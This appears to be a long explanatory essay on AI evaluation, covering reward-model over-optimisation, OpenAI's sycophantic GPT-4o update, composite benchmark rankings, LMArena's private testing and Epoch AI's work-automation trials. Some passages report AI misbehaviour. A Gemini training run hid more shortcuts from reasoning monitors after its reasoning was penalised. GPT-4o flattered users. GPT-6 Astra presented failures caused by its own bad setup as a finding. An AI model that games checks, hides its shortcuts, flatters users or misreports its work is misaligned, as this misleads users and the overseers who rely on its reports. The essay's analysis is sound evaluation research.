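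Collecting fresh labels looked more promising. If a team collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal distances along the way, final quality should rise by $b\,d \ln k$. On the reinforcement-learning curve above, the gain at $d = 4.5$ is 1.8, and four rounds would raise it to 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this effect from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

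### What later work has confirmed and changed

The fall in quality also occurs with methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for answer length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Removing one known flaw from a proxy may therefore leave many others for training to exploit.

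Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the team allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

A team that has compared $M$ pairs of answers has information about at most $2M$ answers, so it can't do better than pick the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $2M$ random answers lies at most about $\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

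The square root of $K$ matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues found. The formula also implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling $K$ safely requires squaring that number, for example from 1,000 to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. With noisy labels, where about a third of the choices differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. The exact shape is less certain than those figures suggest, because for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. Formulas in which quality rose in proportion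 to the data, or to its square root, fitted much worse, so the steeply diminishing returns seem well supported.

But this experiment also used a model in place of people, and the researchers reweighted or selected stored answers instead of training a model by reinforcement learning. They left human preferences and real training for future work.

Proposed ways to reduce over-optimisation include combining several reward models and lowering the score where a reward model is unsure. These methods address the gap between the reward model and the labels, but they don't help when the labels themselves are wrong, as when raters choose an answer that only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues listed the gap between labels and actual quality as the main limitation of their work.

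### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when user approval is a misleading label. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, changes to the assistant's memory, and fresher data. OpenAI often tests small training adjustments separately before combining them and evaluating the resulting model, and each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own.

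One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

Changes that are harmless individually could together cause harm. Suppose training initially scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.3 points ahead, but all three put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead, so training begins to favour it.

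The combined model did well in the offline tests and the A/B test, but neither measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of its deployment process. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, because some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

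OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the concerns of some experts, who felt that the model was slightly off. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". To reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, before it restored the previous version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

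OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when an A/B test looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

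The fault began in training, but the failure in evaluation was more serious because companies run tests to catch training that has gone wrong. The A/B test judged the model by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, and usage, and training had just rewarded the model for thumbs ratings. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved. The company then launched the model despite the only check that had shown a sign of trouble.

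A criterion fixed in advance would have caught the problem only if it had included sycophancy, because the update would have passed on the measures OpenAI was already using. The company had good reason to include it, since it had discussed the risk and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

The rule that late discoveries can stop a launch but not justify one might only have delayed this launch, because the testers' doubts were vague and partly about tone and style. A company that abandoned every update that felt slightly off to someone would also lose many good ones.

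A sycophancy guardrail may need only a few hundred test conversations. If the old model sides with users who are in the wrong in 40% of test conversations and the new model does so in 55%, about 170 conversations per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Experiments on flattering answers

OpenAI's account doesn't settle whether people in general prefer flattery that is bad for them, or whether one company made an unlucky combination of changes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

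One study tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts. Each read either an AI reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other, with 95% confidence intervals. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, except for trust, where the scale began at 0.

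| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
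| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants gave better ratings to the sycophantic model, which made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would probably have favoured it too. Participants didn't seem to notice the bias, since they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other one.

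Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the research in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants in total. In that version, the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The experiments are good evidence that people prefer agreement, but weaker evidence of how much harm it does. In the live experiment, the alternative was a model told to treat the person's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some people may have marked it down for being harsh, and a balanced adviser might have done better. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised. In a real conflict, the person may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this last problem, because outside readers had already judged the poster to be wrong.

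Training can amplify a small preference, such as half a point on a seven-point scale. Suppose users prefer a flattering reply to an honest one 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on those choices scores the flattering reply 0.2 points higher. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Aouad and colleagues used, training multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation. If the two replies were equally likely at first and $\beta$ is 10, the trained model chooses the flattering one 88% of the time.

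The support assistant has a similar problem with refunds. A customer who has just been promised a refund will probably press thumbs-up, and will learn only later that the company doesn't owe it. Training on those ratings would reward the assistant for the mistaken promises the company is trying to prevent.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Reward scores can also mislead when engineers use them to discourage bad behaviour. Developers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it takes shortcuts, such as passing an automatic check without doing the task. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well as the answers.

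*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, as measured by the frequency of related terms in the model's reasoning. But solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

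If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise means it took 1,260 over the same number of tasks at the end, the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A team that only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved, even though shortcuts had become more common and unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled.

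This looks like causal Goodhart. The model's remarks about shortcuts had been a sign that it was taking them, and the penalty suppressed the remarks without preventing the shortcuts. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training makes any penalised text less likely, including an honest admission.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first one.

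OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models may be far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Google's case is a reason to check any such improvement by examining the models' work, since fewer admissions of cheating would not be enough to confirm it.

### When approval data remain useful

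Companies still have good reason to consider what users think. OpenAI still considered the thumbs signal useful after the GPT-4o update, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, optimising an imperfect reward model improved the answers before it made them worse. A company that did not train on approval would give up that initial improvement, and it might have no better signal for qualities like tact and clarity.

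User approval is most useful when people can judge an answer at the moment they rate it. A customer knows right away whether a password reset worked or an explanation was clear. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel, or is promised a refund, may not know for weeks whether the answer was good. A company could train on ratings for the first kind of request and use expert review or later outcomes for the second.

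The support company can also delay the rating. If it counted a thumbs-up only when the customer did not come back within seven days, many wrong promises would stop earning a reward. The company would have fewer ratings and would have to wait a week for each one, but this matters little when it can train on months of stored chats. Some bias would remain, because some customers would discover the mistake after the week was over.

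The amount of optimisation also matters. If we treat ten finished versions as random draws, choosing the one with the best ratings gives a KL divergence of only about 1.4 nats by the best-of-n formula. Reinforcement learning can go much further because it keeps adjusting the model to raise the score. Approval is therefore safer for choosing among a few versions than as a training target, as long as training has not already optimised it. Training had already done so in the GPT-4o update, and public rankings built from user votes can have the same problem if developers train on similar votes.

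If a company does train on approval, it needs to collect fresh ratings as the model changes and end training when an independent measure of quality stops improving. For the support assistant, that measure could be how often customers' problems stay resolved, with expert checks for wrong refund promises as a guardrail. The company must keep both out of the reward, or they will no longer be independent.

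The independent measure also becomes a target, because engineers will keep the changes that improve it, but the pressure on it is much weaker than the pressure on the reward. An engineer might compare a few dozen versions on the measure, while a training run can adjust the model many thousands of times to raise its reward. The company can reduce the pressure further by using new test conversations for each release. People will still need to read some of the answers, because a flaw that nobody has thought to measure won't appear in either the reward or the independent test.

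## Composite benchmark scores and public rankings

Most companies that use a language model buy access to one instead of training their own, and many start their shortlist from a public ranking. These rankings usually combine several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one composite score. The method of combining them can determine which model ranks first, even when nobody disputes the individual results.

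### Means, rescaled means and win rates

Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tests, and model B scores 60, 55 and 55. The simplest composite is the arithmetic mean. If $x_k(m)$ is the score of model $m$ on test $k$, and there are $K$ tests, it is

$$\text{mean}(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k(m)$$

Model A leads model B by 63.3 to 56.7 on the mean of three tests. The mean gives a point the same value on every test, so A's 30-point lead on the first test outweighs B's five-point leads on the other two. Giving points equal value is doubtful if models usually differ by 20 points on the first test and by only two on the others, because a five-point lead on either of those is then more impressive than a 30-point lead on the first.

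Rescaling puts the tests on a common range before averaging:

$$\text{rescaled mean}(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{x_k(m) - l_k}{h_k - l_k}$$

Here $l_k$ and $h_k$ are the bottom and top of the range for test $k$. If we use the lowest and highest scores among the ranked models, A gets 1, 0 and 0 while B gets 0, 1 and 1, so B leads by an average of 0.67 to 0.33. This gives the gap between the best and worst models equal weight on every test, however small the gap is.

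The mean win rate ignores the size of the gaps. With $M$ models and no ties, it is the share of all head-to-head comparisons that a model wins:

$$\text{win rate}(m) = \frac{\text{number of comparisons that } m \text{ wins}}{K(M-1)}$$

B beats A on two of three tests, so it leads 67% to 33%. Suppose two weaker models, C and D, then join the ranking.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean | Rescaled mean | Win rate |
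|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 0.87 | 7 of 9 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 55 | 56.7 | 0.67 | 6 of 9 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 0.49 | 4 of 9 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 30 | 43.3 | 0.11 | 1 of 9 |

A now leads on win rate, although neither A nor B has changed. A beats both new models on every test, but B beats them only on the second and third. A also now leads on the rescaled mean, because D's scores of 30 on the second and third tests widen the range, reducing B's lead on those tests from the whole range to a fifth of it.

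The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the model's own scores. Rescaling avoids it too if the operator fixes the range in advance, for example from the score of random guessing to a perfect score.

### Arrow's theorem

The reversal isn't a peculiarity of win rates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' rankings of candidates, which applies to benchmarks if we treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. With three or more models and at least two tests, no rule for turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all four conditions, which *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) lists:

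- Universal domain: the rule works for any set of rankings.
- Pareto principle: if every test ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single test always settles the overall order.

Win rates break the independence condition. An operator could satisfy it by comparing models two at a time and ranking the one that wins more tests higher, so that adding other models would not change the order of any pair. But the resulting ranking can be circular. If three tests order three models as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tests to one.

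The theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean because it uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. This helps only if points on different tests are comparable, an assumption that was already doubtful.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) used the theorem to study benchmarks made of several tasks and, according to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), found a trade-off between diversity and stability. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank models differently, and stable if trivial changes, such as adding a weak model, do not alter the existing models' order. For example, when models are ranked by win rate and every task places A above B, A beats B and every model that B beats, so adding another model cannot reverse their order. Such reversals require tasks that disagree, but there is little reason to run several tasks that always agree.

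The theorem also allows for any set of rankings, but real ones may be more regular. *Beyond Arrow* points to single-peaked structure in HELM MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that, for each test, models rank lower the further they are from the top model on either side. Deciding each pair of models by a majority of tests then never produces a cycle. A team would have to check its own tests for this structure before relying on it.

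### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A mean is fair only if every model has taken the same tests, and they rarely have, because developers report different results and old tests become too easy for new models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model. Its predicted score for model $m$ on benchmark $k$ is

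$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(C_m - D_k)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_k$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_k$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With $a_k = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of ability brings 73%, two bring 88% and three bring 95%, so seven points near the top are worth as much as 23 in the middle. Epoch AI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

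The formula assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything. Highly specialised models can therefore score low despite being very capable in their field, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The calculation also fits all the data together, so new results can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. This may be why Epoch AI has published scores of both 161 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

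Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI also computes versions of the index from the benchmarks in a single field. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A company choosing a coding assistant by the overall ranking alone would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

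Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had already found in May that most generations of Claude models did better on software than expected from their overall scores. A predictable gap like this is a reason to use the software index when choosing a model for a software product.

The two-point lead was also small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals of 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5 and 159 to 164 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the intervals for the two newer models are as wide, they overlap heavily. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty about the lead, because both models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and part of the error affects them equally. Even so, I would not expect a careful buyer to pay much for a two-point lead.

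### The Artificial Analysis revision of September 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, uses a weighted mean to calculate its composite score. The current version, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, covers nine evaluations in four categories weighted at 25% each. One evaluation produces ratings instead of percentages, so the company converts them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, regardless of which other models are in the ranking.

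In September 2026 the company revised the index twice within days of GPT-6 Astra's release.

| Version | Main change | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | In use when Astra came out | 66 | 61 | 0 |
| 4.2 | Adds long office projects and questions on PDF documents, drops a science test | First place | Second place | 4 |
| 4.3 | Harder terminal tasks, and business workflows in place of a banking test | 53 | 53 | 6 |

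On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66, and its page *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists Astra at 61 under the same version. By 9 September the two were level at 53, according to *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Fable 5.1's index score fell 13 points because the tests changed, not because the model got worse. The model scored 91.4% on the old terminal test, which left other models little room to score higher, and 52.0% on the new one, where Astra scored 59.1%. Scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable.

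Artificial Analysis (2026) said it changed the index just after a major release because it had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent launches, models had saturated the science test, and it wanted more tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. Those tests rose from 20% of the weight to 40%, and then to 45%. Neither version is the true ranking, and a support company that had written "buy the top model on this index" into its criterion on 1 September would have needed a tie-breaker eight days later. A criterion that relies on a public index should therefore name the version.

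Readers can also use the weights in Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 to work out how much each test contributed to a gain. Astra scored 19.2 points higher than its predecessor on the terminal test, which has a weight of 10% and so adds 1.9 points to the index. Its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, which adds another two points at a weight of 5%. This rate is the share of questions Astra answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Together, these changes account for about four of the six points Astra gained. A support company would care far more about the fall in hallucinations than about terminal tasks.

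A tied score can hide a large difference in price. Astra cost $3.26 per task on the index and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

A model's score also depends on the test's scoring rule. On the business workflows, Astra scored 68.5% with credit for partly finished tasks, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of them. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company whose staff won't check the work.

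Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published two leaderboards from one benchmark. The main one covers 11 fields, including chip design and law. The other leaves out three fields where safety filters sometimes block a model from attempting the task, and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think one can argue that either leaderboard is the correct one. For a buyer, the choice depends on the product. A biology company should count the refusals because its staff would run into those filters every day, but a law firm can ignore them.

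### Votes on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the more helpful one, a process described in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The votes become ratings through the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that engineers use to train reward models, here on a different scale:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

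A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them. The formula assumes that each model has a single strength for all prompts and voters. If a model writes better poems but gives worse tax advice than its rival, its rating depends on how many visitors ask for poems. Rank reversal can happen here as well. When every pair of models has met equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks them by total wins, so in the earlier example A would overtake B once C and D joined.

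In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena. An experimental version, optimised for conversation and unavailable for the public to download, had earned that ranking. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to update its policies, then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd.

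The released version also scores well below the leaders of the time on Epoch AI's index, which uses benchmarks instead of votes. It has a score of 133, compared with 137 for an update to DeepSeek-V3 and 145 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in the two weeks before it. The votes for the experimental version were presumably genuine, but nobody could deploy that version.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that LMArena let a small group of developers test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta had tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release. This breaks the ratings' assumption that published results are an unbiased sample. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

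Luck alone would rarely produce a 100-point gain. When a model has 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, chance typically moves its rating by about six points, so the best of ten identical models would be rated about ten points too high. A 100-point gain requires either far fewer votes or real differences in how much voters like the versions. New votes after release will remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from choosing the most popular of many versions. In that case, the ranking partly reflects how many attempts each developer had.

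LMArena disputed the paper's analysis, replying that any developer could submit more versions, so a rival that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use would make no sense. It was open to one suggestion, which was to change how it samples models for comparison. The reply is reasonable when a developer releases the version voters liked best, since users get that version. But readers of the ranking still can't tell whether a model had one attempt or 27, and LMArena could publish the number of attempts without publishing scores for unreleased models.

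### The case for a single number

Averaging reduces noise. If ten tests are each off by about three points, independently of each other, their mean is off by about one.

Benchmarks also overlap in what they measure. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 systems across more than 50 benchmarks. The single combination of scores that best captured the differences between systems explained 67.1% of the variation at the level of whole benchmarks. For 17 of 54 benchmarks, results on other benchmarks predicted a system's missing results better than its remaining results on the same benchmark did. A general score is therefore informative even about benchmarks it leaves out.

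For individual tasks, the same kind of combination explained only 32.0% of the variation. Some of the drop is noise, since a single task usually has a pass-or-fail result that could have gone the other way, and some must come from skills specific to certain tasks. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 systems.

A common factor is most useful for telling strong models from weak ones. Suppose a model's score in any one field typically differs from its overall score by three points. If one model leads another by 20 points overall, it will almost certainly lead in the field a company cares about. If it leads by two points, the chance falls to about 68%. Buyers are usually choosing between models with close overall scores, because they have already ruled out the weak ones.

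The remaining argument for a composite score is that people can remember and compare one number. This helps with following progress over the years or explaining it to the public, but a team about to spend a large budget on one model can read a table with four columns. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, neither of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index met the company's standard for its own employees' work.

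A composite score is a good way to shortlist models, but it can give heavy weight to skills that matter little for a particular product, so it is a poor way to make the final choice. For example, half of the current Artificial Analysis index comes from coding and science, which a support assistant hardly needs.

### Reweighting for a product

Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, lists Mistral Large 4's overall score as 26.0, with category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. For a user who needs 60% knowledge work and 40% general questions, the weighted total would be 37.0. For one who needs 70% science and 30% coding, it would be 14.8. These totals have no meaning alone, but applying the same weights to every candidate can change their ranking.

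Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* provides weights for several professions, based on how often each capability appears in real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, office work done by agents counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. An index for one profession is closer to a product's actual use than a general index is, although no company's work matches the average of its profession.

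The support company can work out its own weights by sorting a random sample of 500 customer chats. Suppose 300 need work in the order and billing systems, 200 need an answer from company documents, and none need code. The company then finds a public test for each kind of work and compares three models.

| Model | Coding | Work in business systems | Questions on documents | Equal weights | Support weights (0%, 60%, 40%) |
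|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Q | 52 | 58 | 64 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| R | 60 | 62 | 57 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

P ranks first with equal weights and last with the company's weights. As with any criterion, the company should choose the weights before it looks at the scores.

The right weights are uncertain. Weighting by number of chats counts a password reset the same as a disputed bill, and managers who care more about costly mistakes might raise the share for business systems. Suppose they consider 40% to 80% reasonable for business systems and up to 10% for coding, with documents making up the rest. A weighted mean is linear in its weights, so the company needs to check only the extreme combinations. Q beats P by 3.4 to 7.2 points in all of them. With the rest split as before, P would win only if coding counted for more than 26%.

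The ranking of Q and R depends on the category weights. The gap ranges from a 2.6-point lead for Q to a 3.3-point lead for R, and with coding excluded, the order flips once business systems make up more than about 64% of the weight.

The company should report sampling error separately, because agreement across weights doesn't remove it. If each test has 500 independent tasks, the margin of error on a difference at the support weights is about 4.4 points. Q's 6.4-point lead over P exceeds that margin, but its 0.4-point lead over R is well within it. The company can drop P and compare Q and R on its own stored chats.

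## Benchmark scores compared with finished work

The support company's weighted ranking is only as reliable as the public tests behind it. A model might score 58% on a test called "work in business systems" because it handles orders well, or because it can process the test's unusual file format. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

A test can be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives much the same result, without being valid. Counting the words in the assistant's replies would be almost perfectly reliable but useless for finding out whether customers got help. Poor reliability does limit validity, however. If 64% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between models and the rest is noise, the scores' correlation with any outcome can't exceed √0.64, or 0.8.

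Making a test harder doesn't make it valid. Requiring every answer to be in an awkward data format, for example, would lower scores for reasons unrelated to support work. Difficulty matters mainly because a test that every model passes, or every model fails, can't show which models are better.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They used a keyword search to cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

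The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from the results. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and its scoring checks whether the answer matches exactly.

Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from data that was already available, and another 27% took some of their items from such data. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

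Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

The review's own percentages involve judgement too. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale called the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}$$

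Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and $q$ is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random answers. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means two reviewers agree 76% of the time, so a difference of a few points between these percentages is weak evidence.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which apply directly to a company building its own test. They want benchmark makers to define precisely the ability being tested and to say which parts of it the test leaves out. They also recommend separate tests for unrelated skills, such as following a format, and sampling items from the whole range of tasks. They advise anyone who reuses an older dataset to explain what changed and compare results on both versions.

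Another check is whether a test's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check for 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is hard to achieve when one general factor explains about two-thirds of the differences between systems, as it did in the Harbor comparison.

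### Epoch AI's automation reports

A more direct check is to give models real work and grade it as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

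In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders marked the models' work by hand against a rubric of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, though those with downloadable weights struggled even there. Results were worse on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed too much information into its chart, while a staff designer's version was clean and simple.

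A model may score 65% by meeting mostly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show how close it is to doing the job. Hong and colleagues write that the company would have rejected or revised the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of requirements but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 90% of the time will meet all 20 only about 12% of the time.

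Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models met the lower contractor standard when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about using models as graders.

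With 11 tasks, as in October, a 17-point gap between the two models would be just statistically significant if the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. If the standard deviation were larger, a buyer could not rule out luck as the explanation for the gap.

A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a second hint that the index and the work diverge. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on Epoch AI's work, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, when the older model's index score was 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties on the index with Fable 5.2, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 174, several points above GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds of tasks and grading were comparable, OpenAI's model improved on benchmarks without getting better at Epoch AI's work.

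That doesn't make Fable 5.2 better at everyone's work. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but found it weak at software engineering. Their tasks span many fields, while Epoch AI's come from one research organisation.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also partly explains why every model failed every task. The company had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average will understate how much of the company's work models can take over.

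### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software offers a cleaner comparison because people can review the same code that automatic tests check. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, then writes a patch to fix it. The automatic grader runs tests that failed before the patch and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

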